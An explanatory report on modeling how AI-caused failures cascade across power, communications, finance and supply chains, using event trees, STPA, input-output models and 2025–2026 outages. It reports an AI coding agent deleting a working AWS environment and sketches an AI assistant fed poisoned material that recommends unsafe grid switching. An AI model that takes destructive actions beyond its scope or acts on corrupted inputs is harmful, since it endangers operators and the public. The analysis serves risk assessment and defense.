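# Modeling how AI-caused failures cascade across interdependent infrastructure

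## Dependencies, cascades and common causes

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose loss would quickly harm public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, communications, transport, health care and banking. The exact list varies by country. These systems depend on one another. A telephone exchange needs electricity, a power company needs telephone and data lines to reach its substations, and both need diesel deliveries for their generators. When one system fails, it may cause others to fail, and a sequence in which each failure causes the next is called a cascade. Modelers try to predict which systems would stop, in what order, and for how long. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new source of initial failures because infrastructure operators are bringing it into their daily work and attackers are using it too.

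Power, communications, finance and supply chains are enough to show the problem. Power means the generation and delivery of electricity. Communications covers phone networks, the internet and the data centers behind online services. Finance covers banks, payments and markets. Supply chains are the firms that make, store and move goods, including fuel. Each pair of these systems has at least one link that people rely on daily without noticing.

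| Pair | An everyday dependency |
|---|---|
| Power and communications | A phone mast needs electricity from the grid. |
| Power and finance | A shop's card terminal needs electricity. |
| Power and supply chains | A filling station needs electricity to pump fuel into a truck. |
| Communications and finance | A card payment needs a data link to the bank that approves it. |
| Communications and supply chains | A warehouse needs a network connection to receive orders. |
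| Finance and supply chains | A supplier needs payment, or a bank's credit, before it ships. |

Every row describes a dependency, a one-way link in which system B needs a service from system A. If A also needs B, the link is an interdependency. Power and communications are the standard example, since phone masts need the grid and the grid's operators need the phone network. The return path can also be indirect. For example, a power plant needs fuel, the fuel distributor needs the phone network, and the phone network needs the power plant. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a direct need "first-order" and a need that runs through one other system "second-order". A household has a first-order dependency on its local substation and a second-order dependency on whatever keeps the substation running.

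### Four kinds of dependency

Most later work sorts these links into the four classes set out by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*: physical, cyber, geographic and logical. The paper cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis, then still under way, as proof that trouble in one infrastructure reaches others. Lewis and Petit, who work at Argonne, the US national laboratory that published the scheme, call it the most widely used in homeland security.

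A physical dependency carries a good or a resource, such as electricity to a water pump or diesel to a generator. A cyber dependency carries information, and its failure often looks mild at first. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) reproduces an example from Idaho National Laboratory in which a power grid loses its remote control system. The loss does not by itself shut the grid down, but the operators can no longer monitor the grid or work its breakers remotely, which leaves them unable to deal with the next fault.

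Two systems are geographically dependent if they are close enough together for one local event to hit both. The usual example is a bridge that carries both telephone and power lines. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, records the objection that such cases are not dependencies, because the collapse of the bridge is a shared cause of both failures. The objection is right if a dependency means needing a service, because the phone line does not use any service from the power line beside it. A modeler does better to record the bridge as something both lines are exposed to and to draw no link between the lines.

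Logical dependency was first defined as any link that is not physical, cyber or geographic. In practice it covers links that run through human decisions, prices and rules. Petit and Lewis give the example of Chalk River, a Canadian reactor site that made a third of the world's medical radioisotopes. In 2009 a government-ordered shutdown over heavy-water leaks stopped production there. Only one of the other four reactors that made the isotopes was producing at the time, and a worldwide shortage followed. Because the shortage was caused by a safety ruling, nobody could have predicted it from a map of pipes and cables.

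Analysts have mostly neglected logical dependencies. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the class has become a catch-all for "human factors" that dependency assessments rarely include. They attribute this neglect to the field's origins in engineering and in physical and cyber security. Modeling these dependencies properly would require data on staffing, budgets, procedures and contracts. The gap matters for AI because software that places orders, sets prices or advises a control room is involved in the human decisions behind these dependencies.

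### Cascading, escalating and common-cause failures

The 2001 scheme also distinguishes three types of failure involving several infrastructures. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure causes a failure in another. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one infrastructure worsens or prolongs a separate disruption in another. In a common-cause failure, several infrastructures fail together because the same cause directly affects each of them.

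In 2004, a broken water pipe in Rome flooded a major telecommunications site and disrupted several organizations that depended on it. Fiumicino Airport lost check-in, ticketing and baggage services, banks and post offices suffered delays, a news agency could not transmit data, and the power distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) use this well-documented cascade as their worked example in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*.

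Escalation occurs when one disruption worsens another that has a separate cause. If a storm cuts a town's phone line, for example, a fuel shortage that began weeks earlier can prolong the outage by keeping the repair crew from driving there.

CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telecommunication and power lines at the same time. The Rome flood caused a smaller common-cause failure. The site had a main power supply, backup generators and batteries, but water knocked out the main supply, kept the generators from starting and damaged the batteries. This failure inside one building then started a cascade outside it. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) also notes that common-cause failures and cascades can combine in this way.

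A cascade and a common-cause failure look the same to an outside observer, because several systems are down at once, but they need different remedies. A bank that fears a cascade from its phone company can buy a second line from a competitor. If both companies run the same software and receive the same faulty update, the second line fails along with the first. How much protection the second line provides therefore depends on the probability that both lines fail together, which can't be determined just from how they are connected.

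Power engineers use "cascade" more narrowly. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* gives both the 2001 definition by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, in which the failure must cross from one infrastructure into another, and the definition used by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC defines a cascade as the uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another. A blackout that stays within the grid is therefore a cascade under NERC's definition but not under the 2001 one. Both definitions fit the plain sense of one failure causing the next, but anyone comparing counts of cascades from the two traditions should check which definition each count is based on.

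### Buffers and time

A buffer, such as a battery, a fuel tank, a stock of parts or a cash reserve, delays the effect of losing a supply. A phone mast with a four-hour battery keeps working through a three-hour blackout but fails for the last hour of a five-hour one. The grid fails in the same way both times, and a diagram of who depends on whom is identical in both cases. In the simplest model, the mast's outage lasts max(0, D − B) hours, where D is the length of the blackout and B is the battery life remaining when it starts. After the three-hour blackout, the battery has one hour left, so a second blackout that evening would shut down the mast much sooner unless the battery has recharged.

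The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 showed how a large power failure spreads to services that depend on electricity. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, told a meeting of internet network operators that the grid lost 15 gigawatts in five seconds. Trains, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately. Mobile data kept working for about two hours and calls for about four.

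Those are round figures, and the measured decline was more gradual. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found that the share of mobile users in Portugal with no service at all rose from below 0.1% to over 10% within two hours. It passed one in three that evening as batteries and generators ran down. In Spain, the study found, small cells and other sites with little backup dropped out within half an hour. A model that gives every mast the same four-hour battery would miss this gradual decline and show all the masts failing at once. The core of the internet stayed up, though many users could not reach it. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four exchange points in the region fell by 33% to 70% within minutes and then held at ordinary night-time levels, because routers and data centers had generators and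 batteries.

Buffers also have dependencies. A generator, for example, needs fuel deliveries to keep running once its tank is empty. Beck Peccoz describes closed filling stations and huge traffic jams that made it impossible to refill the tanker trucks that supply generators. The blackout both drained the generators' tanks and obstructed their refilling. This comes close to escalation, but it isn't escalation in the strict sense because both problems had the same cause.

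Backup power at mobile masts varies considerably between countries and sites. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, examined mast records and modeled outages of different lengths. According to ISPreview's summary, about 20% of UK mast sites have at least an hour of backup and only 5% have six hours or more. Even so, around two thirds of the population could still make emergency calls in a one-hour power cut, because phones switch to any working network. Spain's government plans a decree requiring larger operators to keep service active for at least four hours in a blackout, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Spain To Require Carriers To Keep Mobile Networks Live During Power Outages*. Four hours would have covered the afternoon of April 28, but not the evening, when losses in Portugal peaked.

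Time can enter a model without a detailed account of every battery. Stergiopoulos and colleagues ask infrastructure owners to rate the worst impact I of losing a supplier, from 1 to 9, and the time T at which that worst point arrives, on a ten-step scale running from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. The impact at an earlier step t then follows one of three curves:

- slow growth: I^(t/T)
- linear growth: I × t/T
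- rapid growth: I × log_T(t)

Suppose the worst impact is 9 and arrives after four weeks, which is step 9. Three hours into the failure, at step 3, the slow curve gives an impact of about 2.1, the linear curve 3 and the rapid curve 4.5. Owners who agree on the worst impact and when it arrives can therefore still differ by about a factor of two on the impact at three hours, depending on which curve they choose. That choice is a judgment rather than a measurement, as are the other inputs.

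### What every cascade model needs

Any model of a cascade has to specify four things, explicitly or by assumption. The initial disturbance is the first loss of function put into the model, including what fails, how much of it, and for how long. The propagation rule determines when a failure in one place causes a failure in another. Buffers determine how long each part can keep working after a failure elsewhere. Recovery is how fast things come back, and in what order. For the phone mast, these are a five-hour blackout, the rule that a mast without power stops working, a four-hour battery, and a restart when the grid returns.

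The propagation rule is usually the hardest part to fill in. Stergiopoulos and colleagues assign a likelihood to each link, multiply the likelihoods along the chain, then multiply the result by the impact at the far end. Three links at 0.5 each give 0.125, and with an impact of 8 the risk at the end of the chain is 1. When the likelihoods are unknown, as they often are, Stergiopoulos and colleagues set each one to 1, so every dependent system fails and the same chain scores 8. Scores calculated this way describe the worst case and are not forecasts.

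Evidence for one of these quantities is not evidence for the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an initiating failure, its spread and the loss of recovery each need their own explanation. The paper discusses far larger catastrophes, but the point also applies to a regional outage. Proof that somebody can switch off a substation shows that an initial disturbance is possible, but not that it would spread or prevent recovery.

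The main types of models specify the four quantities differently. Inoperability input-output models start with the share of a sector's planned output that is lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (no output), and pass the loss to other sectors according to how much they rely on that sector. Network models represent substations, masts and other facilities as points joined by lines, remove some points, and count what still functions. Power-flow simulations recalculate the electricity on every line after each failure and disconnect overloaded lines. In contagion models, losses pass from one bank to its creditors until a creditor's reserves absorb them. Agent-based models simulate many separate decision-makers, such as firms or banks, each following rules. These simulated agents need not involve AI.

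### What "AI-caused" covers

Four quite different beginnings go under the name of an AI-caused failure.

- An AI agent makes a mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with permissions someone has given it. One with permission to reconfigure a phone network might disconnect the wrong equipment.
- A person uses AI to help attack an infrastructure operator. The equipment that fails may contain no AI at all.
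- A person attacks an AI system on which an operator relies, so that its output becomes wrong or unavailable.
- A model that many operators share has a fault, and they all receive bad output, or none, at about the same time.

Much of a cascade unfolds the same way whatever caused the initial failure. If an AI agent disconnects a power line by mistake, the load shifts to neighboring lines, just as it would if a tree had brought the line down. The cause matters when it changes one of the four quantities. An attacker may choose the worst place and time. A shared fault makes the initial disturbance appear in several companies at once, which turns a cascade problem into a common-cause problem. Recovery is also harder if the staff restoring service normally work with the AI system that failed.

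*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, examines what recent general-purpose AI adds to the 2001 scheme. In its hypothetical example, a transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance, and an attacker corrupts material the assistant uses. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An operator short of time accepts it, neighboring systems come under stress, and other tools reuse the same wrong information and slow the recovery.

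Their first addition is coupling through software. Automated forecasting, dispatch and protection systems can react to one another's output even where no one has mapped a link between them. The second is exposure through shared models, where one compromised supplier affects many operators. Neither strictly needs a new class, because an operator that relies on an AI service has a cyber dependency on it, and a fault in a model that many operators use is a common cause. The review also says that shared-model exposure is not wholly new. AI changes how many such links exist and how hard they are to see, since a utility may not know which model is inside a product it has bought.

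Thapa and colleagues also argue that AI will speed up cascades. They write that failures through physical interdependencies spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, while AI-mediated failures may spread at the speed of automation. The Iberian blackout does not fit that contrast well, because the grid collapsed in seconds and card payments stopped at once without AI being involved. Where people had hours to respond, batteries and fuel tanks had given them that time. An AI-caused failure would be faster mainly where it bypasses those backups, such as when a wrong instruction reaches equipment that still has power.

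The review covers security and includes accidents only where they overlap with misuse, compromise or loss of control, so it leaves out much of what an AI agent might do wrong unprompted. Of its 226 sources, 157 concern new attack and defense capabilities, and only 23 concern propagation from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence on propagation is sparse because AI-mediated cascades between sectors are hard to observe and validate. They also warn that the counts measure what people have published, not how often anything happens. Estimates of how far an AI-caused failure would spread therefore have to rely heavily on evidence from blackouts, floods and software faults that did not involve AI.

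## How an AI failure or attack starts an outage

An AI system's wrong answer can cause an outage only if it reaches equipment or a person who acts on it. To include an AI failure or attack in a cascade model, an analyst first has to translate it into an initial disturbance. This requires knowing what the AI system or the attacker has permission to change, how many sites the change reaches at once, how long the effect lasts, and whether anyone can undo it.

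### Permissions, reach, duration and repair

An AI agent's permissions limit the damage it can do directly. An agent that can only read a network's logs cannot disconnect anything, though its summary may mislead an engineer. An agent that can make changes without approval can cause an outage by itself. For example, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour interruption the previous December after Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an employee's access controls were wrong and that any other tool with the same access could have done the same damage. It added that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. The dispute is mostly about blame. On either account, somebody's settings allowed an agent to delete a working system, and the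 loss was too narrow to spread far.

The number of sites an AI agent's error initially affects depends on what the agent changes. Editing one router's settings affects one site, but editing the template for every router may affect them all. The size of the initial failure also depends on which system is being modeled. On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departures after a flood of data on its telecommunications network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's early findings pointed to two places, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, yet the trouble spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centers. A model of the FAA's network should start with two faulty sites and try to reproduce that spread. A model of air travel should start with nearly all departures halted for almost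 five hours, because starting with two faulty sites would make the event look trivial.

Microsoft's email outage the day before presents the same choice. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that a 14% cut in gateway server capacity was followed by the failure of more than 80% of the affected servers. A modeler would enter the 14% cut when modeling Microsoft's network, but the loss of email when modeling a law firm that depends on it.

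A fault's duration is the time it takes to notice the fault, find its source and correct it. Finding the source can take longer than correcting the fault. The FAA's network stabilized once its contractor, L3Harris, blocked the two sites, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticized L3Harris for taking too long to pinpoint them.

Some losses remain after service returns. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes attacks on supermarket refrigerators across Europe that spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. By contrast, Microsoft's email was down for almost 24 hours, but users lost no messages, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A model should include both the time to restart the refrigerators and the time to restock the food.

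### An event tree with invented numbers

An event tree sets out what can happen between the AI event and the loss of service. It starts from one initiating event and splits wherever a safeguard or an operator can succeed or fail, with a probability on each branch. The method was first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

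Suppose a phone company lets an AI agent change router settings, and the agent issues a harmful change. The probabilities in this example are invented. An automatic check blocks 90% of harmful changes. Of the rest, 80% go to one site, because the company releases most changes in stages, and 20% go to every site. Staff undo a single-site change within an hour 90% of the time. When every site is down, they do so only 50% of the time, because they normally reach the routers over the network that has just failed.

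| Result of one harmful change | Calculation | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks it | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| One site down, up to an hour | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| One site down, longer | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Every site down, up to an hour | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Every site down, longer | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.010 |

If the agent issues 20 harmful changes a year, the company should expect 0.2 long network-wide outages a year, or one every five years. The tree doesn't cover the later effects on services such as card payments or fuel deliveries. A cascade model estimates those, using one of the last four rows as its initial disturbance.

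These probabilities are easy to misestimate because each is conditional on the branches before it. If the automatic check runs on the same AI model as the agent, it will tend to miss the errors the agent makes. If it blocks half of the harmful changes instead of 90%, the probability in the last row rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the company should expect a long network-wide outage every year. An engineer who tested the check only on ordinary human mistakes would not detect this problem.

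### How STPA finds the branches

An event tree contains only the branches that its analyst thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, is a systematic way to look for those branches. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as callers being unable to reach an ambulance, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a control diagram showing who or what gives commands, to which equipment, and what information comes back. For the phone company, the diagram would show the agent sending settings to the routers, the routers returning status data, and an engineer supervising the agent.

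The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four prompts, which for a command to shut down a router might produce these answers:

- Not giving the command causes harm: the agent leaves a faulty router running while it floods the network.
- Giving it causes harm: the agent shuts down a router that carries emergency calls.
- The timing or order is wrong: the agent shuts down the old route before the new one works.
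- It stops too soon or lasts too long: the agent leaves a router off after maintenance has finished.

Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. The agent may be working from an old network map, or the status data may arrive late. The engineer may approve so many commands a day that approval has become automatic. Each reason suggests a branch for the tree or a safeguard missing from it, but STPA doesn't supply any probabilities.

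Its main advantage over a search for broken parts is that it covers cases where nothing broke. The FAA ground stop may be one such case. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said had emerged despite years of testing and qualifying the equipment (Burke 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of one of the devices, said the device worked exactly as configured. If both companies are right, testing each device separately would not have exposed the problem. AI agents create many opportunities for the same kind of failure, since an agent can correctly carry out a valid command at a moment when that command is harmful.

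### Accidents and attacks

Modelers often choose at random which components fail first in an accident, but for an attack they look for the choice that does the most harm. Suppose a region has 100 power lines and blacks out only if one particular pair fails together. If two lines fail at random, the chance that they are that pair is 1 in 4,950 (100 × 99 ÷ 2 possible pairs). An attacker who knows the pair and can reach both lines can cause the blackout on the first try. A spare line that makes an accidental blackout very unlikely may do little against an attack.

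Real accidents cluster where people are changing equipment and when systems are busy, as in both the FAA and Microsoft outages. An AI agent's mistakes would start in the equipment it has permission to change. Instead of choosing the first failure at random, a better model would draw it from a list of that equipment, giving more weight to the items the agent changes most often. If an AI agent deliberately pursued a harmful goal, the modeler should treat it as an attacker, because it would choose its targets.

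Attackers can get into a system without managing to stop it. On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, reported that the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and that the heat supply continued. It suspected that the attackers had used a language model to write part of one destructive program. If so, AI helped with one tool but did not run the attack. To reproduce what happened, a model should start with a loss of monitoring and remote control but no loss of electricity.

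AI has since taken a larger part in attacks. In November 2026 Google said it had for the first time identified attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks without human involvement, according to VandeHei and Allen. Such automation affects how many attacks operators face, and perhaps how many sites an attacker can work on at once, but Google's finding doesn't establish how much service any one attack would stop.

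Attacks can also continue while crews are repairing the damage. Suppose 60 sites are down and crews restore ten an hour. After an accident, everything is back in six hours. If an attacker keeps disabling four sites an hour, the net gain is six an hour and recovery takes ten hours. If the attacker disables ten an hour, 60 sites stay down until someone shuts the attacker out. Many models apply one shock at the start and then let repairs proceed undisturbed, which suits accidents better than attacks. Deciding when to restore a site is also harder during an attack, because operators may lose it again if they haven't removed the attacker.

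### The outages of November 12 to 17, 2026

Within five days, Microsoft's email failed, the FAA stopped departures, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with online banking and payments. United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages around the same time. Many people suspected AI, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported on November 17, in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, that none of the three largest operators had blamed it.

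| Outage | Operator's stated cause | Operator's position on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12–13 | A software bug from July, more traffic and less server capacity | Unrelated to a cyberattack or to AI agents |
| FAA, November 13 | A flood of data that destabilized old equipment | No indication of a cyberattack |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug in systems on its own premises | No evidence of a cyberattack |

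In the fullest account so far, a post-incident report dated November 20, Microsoft (2026) describes a hidden Windows defect that made gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was specific to a configuration that Microsoft's email service used. Planned maintenance had cut capacity by 14%, which alone would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16% (1 ÷ 0.86). Traffic from the Teams chat service had also moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems would have coped with all of this without the defect.

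The explanation for the ground stop has become more detailed but has changed little. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that Duffy, one day after the stop, pointed to L3Harris's work on old technology at a remote location. On November 30, L3Harris blamed incompatible routers and said that recently replacing a copper circuit with fiber had made the problem worse. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) adds that the FAA declined to comment on L3Harris's finding.

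HPE rejects the blame, and its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that L3Harris had configured the device with a feature it did not need (Ryan, 2026, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*). The dispute is about the installation of network equipment, and neither side's account involves AI.

An FBI official traced Chase's problems to a software release that the bank had rolled out earlier that day. This account is more specific than the bank's own statement, but it doesn't include the purpose of the release.

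Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI models had caused the outages, according to three unnamed people who spoke to the *Washington Sun*. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the story and notes that The Next Web had not verified it. Two later statements support parts of it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA outage and to "banking outages" (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Then Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to security patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

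Hurried patching can cause an outage without an agent's mistake, an attack or a fault in a shared model. An AI finds real flaws in software, people rush to fix them before attackers can use them, and one of the fixes breaks something. In a cascade model, this is an ordinary bad update, but AI changes how often such updates arrive and how many companies install them in the same week.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix carried the same small chance of breaking something, breakages would rise about eightfold. This estimate is rough because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update and the chance per fix may have changed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully.

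The patching explanation is strongest for the NSA and Bank of America outages, where people in a position to know have said patching was the cause. It could be true of Chase, since a software release can be a security patch, but a release can also be a new feature. For Microsoft, it depends on why the company made the July change, and its denial that AI agents were involved does not explain why. The explanation is weakest for the ground stop, because the FAA was replacing copper lines for reasons unrelated to AI.

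Several experts doubt that AI explains much about the incidents. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that they had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind that has happened for decades. Security technologist Bruce Schneier said people see patterns whether or not they are there. By contrast, the AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that the companies were probably not being fully candid. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that self-modifying AI programs were overwhelming older systems, but in the same interview he called the incidents unrelated. Neither Marcus nor Mullin gave evidence that AI was the cause.

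Figures from Downdetector, a site where users report problems, can't show whether patching has made outages more common. The site received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year, but counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. Reports can rise while outages fall because one failure at a service as large as Microsoft's can generate a huge number of reports. The low count is also weak evidence that outages have become less common. If major outages happened independently at an average of five per 30 days, there would be three or fewer about 27% of the time.

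Some coverage went well beyond the evidence. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists the ground stop among outages that its headline attributes to AI, although the article itself describes hurried system updates. Anyone compiling a database from such headlines would record the ground stop as an AI failure.

### Estimating the probabilities

Jackson and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper after a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI and some loss-of-control risks, not everyday outages. An analyst filling in the phone company's event tree would still have to use the same kinds of evidence: tests of AI systems, incident records and expert judgment. The workshop participants found serious weaknesses in all three.

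Tests can show that an AI system is able to do something, but they are much less useful for predicting how often people will use that ability or what will happen when they do. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records usually lack detail about what the AI did. The main public lists of software vulnerabilities, for example, do not normally record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Reported damage also varies between sources, which makes backtesting difficult. For the ground stop, Burke gives nearly 10,000 canceled flights, while the FAA counted about 12,462 and warned that the stop had not directly caused all of them. Experts can fill gaps with estimates, but they need data to calibrate those estimates.

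To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of an attack, an analyst also needs to know how attacks go without it, but such cases are becoming hard to find as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to run trials with recruited participants to compare attacks with and without AI.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each new uncertain quantity may be related to all the others. Five quantities have ten pairwise relationships, and ten have 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The phone company's shared AI model showed how harmful that assumption can be. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defense, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Because any set of scenarios leaves some out, the workshop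 participants thought many current estimates were effectively lower bounds.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check a model of one against past cases. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing parts of the model instead, and finding out which inputs change its results most. The phone company could plant harmful changes in a test network and count how many its check blocks. Until it does, estimates of the chance that a harmful change causes a long network-wide outage will vary widely. The chance is 0.001 if the check blocks 99% of harmful changes, but fifty times higher, at 0.05, if it blocks 50%.

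Even so, the company can make some decisions before it knows which figure is right. With either figure, halving the share of changes that go to every site at once would halve the risk of a long network-wide outage. Raising the chance of undoing such a change within an hour from 50% to 60% would cut that risk by only a fifth. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement about which measure helps more can matter more to a decision than an accurate estimate of the risk.

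## Inoperability input-output models

Inoperability input-output models estimate what other sectors lose after an initial disturbance, such as the loss of a fifth of a country's communications for a day. They use a single matrix equation that treats each sector as one unit. The equation comes from the economic model for which Wassily Leontief received the 1973 Nobel Prize. His model uses a table of what industries buy from one another to forecast how a change in one industry affects the rest.

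### Leontief's table

Each row of the table shows where an industry's output goes, and each column shows what an industry buys. Here is an economy with two industries and invented figures, in billions of dollars a year:

| Seller | Sales to power | Sales to communications | Sales to final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Communications | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

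Final buyers are households, governments, investors and foreign customers. The communications industry buys $5 billion of electricity to produce $50 billion of services, or $0.10 per dollar of output. The power industry also buys $0.10 of communications services per dollar of its output. Leontief assumed that these ratios stay fixed, so an industry that doubles its output needs twice as much of every input.

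Let x be the list of total outputs, f the list of sales to final buyers, and A the matrix of ratios. Total output equals sales to other industries plus sales to final buyers:

x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)^-1 f

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The inverse accounts for every round of purchases, starting with the electricity that communications needs, then the communications needed to produce that electricity, and so on.

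### The inoperability equation

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, applied this structure to infrastructure failures. The equation has the same form:

q = Aq + c, so q = (I − A)^-1 c

- q is the list of inoperabilities, one for each system, on the scale from 0 to 1.
- c is the list of direct losses from the external event, before any spread.
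- A now holds dependency coefficients. The entry a_ij is the inoperability that system i suffers if system j stops completely.
- I is the identity matrix, as before.

In this physical version, a coefficient is the share of its service that a system loses when its supplier fails. If a phone network loses 60% of its service when the grid is down, the coefficient is 0.6, even if the network spends little on electricity. No statistical office publishes these numbers, so modelers often ask experts to estimate them, but experts find indirect dependencies hard to judge.

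Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025), give an example with two systems. System 1 loses 60% of its output if system 2 stops, and system 2 loses 30% if system 1 stops. An external event directly disables 80% of system 2:

- q1 = 0.6 × q2
- q2 = 0.3 × q1 + 0.8

Substituting the first line into the second gives q2 = 0.8 / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.98, and q1 is then about 0.59. Following the failure around the loop gives the same answer. The direct loss of 0.8 in system 2 reduces system 1's output by 0.48, which adds 0.144 to system 2's loss, which adds 0.086 to system 1's loss, and the additions shrink toward zero. The interdependency raises system 2's loss from 80% to 98%.

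The equation doesn't cap inoperability at 1. With a direct loss of 0.9 instead of 0.8, system 2's inoperability is 1.10, a loss of 110% of its output. The equation adds the returning loss to the direct loss as if they always affected different parts of the system, but a phone outage can't disable a substation that is already dark.

### Coefficients from national accounts

Joost Santos and Yacov Haimes avoided the shortage of physical data in 2004 with a version that uses national accounts. It starts from a fall in demand. The direct loss, c*, is the drop in final buyers' purchases from an industry divided by that industry's planned output. Each coefficient is Leontief's ratio rescaled by the two industries' sizes:

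a*_ij = a_ij × x_j / x_i

This coefficient is the share of industry i's output that industry j buys. In the invented economy, power buys $10 billion of the $50 billion that communications produces, so the coefficient for communications' loss when power stops is 0.2. Communications buys $5 billion of power's $100 billion output, so the coefficient for power's loss when communications stops is 0.05.

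The two versions look similar but describe different events. In the demand-based version, when power stops, communications loses 20% of its output because it has lost a customer. The calculation does not include phone masts that shut down for lack of electricity. *Supply- and Output-Side Extensions to the Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructures* (2007) describes the method as approximating physical interdependencies from economic transactions. The approximation is poor where an industry spends little on something it can't work without, as most industries do with electricity and data links.

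### Recovery over time

The static equation gives one set of losses and no dates. A dynamic version updates the losses at each time step, usually a day:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

The bracket is the gap between the loss that current conditions would produce and the loss the system has now. K is a diagonal matrix of recovery rates, one for each system, and sets how much of that gap closes in a day. A modeler usually derives each rate from a restoration time:

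k_i = ln(q_i(0) / q_i(T_i)) / (T_i × (1 − a_ii))

Here T_i is the restoration time, q_i(0) and q_i(T_i) are the inoperabilities at the start and end of restoration, and a_ii is the system's dependence on itself, which is zero in the two-system example. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues use restoration times of 14 days for system 1 and 21 days for system 2, and treat a system as restored when 1% of a total loss remains. This gives ln(100)/14 = 0.33 and ln(100)/21 = 0.22.

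The main thing the dynamic version adds is the delay in a system's recovery when it depends on another system. Suppose the external event ends immediately after causing losses of 0.59 in system 1 and 0.98 in system 2. After one day, system 2's loss has fallen to 0.80, but system 1's is still 0.59 because its recovery depends on system 2. System 1's loss falls to 0.55 on the second day. After 14 days, it is still about 10% of output, although system 1's own repairs would have been almost complete by then.

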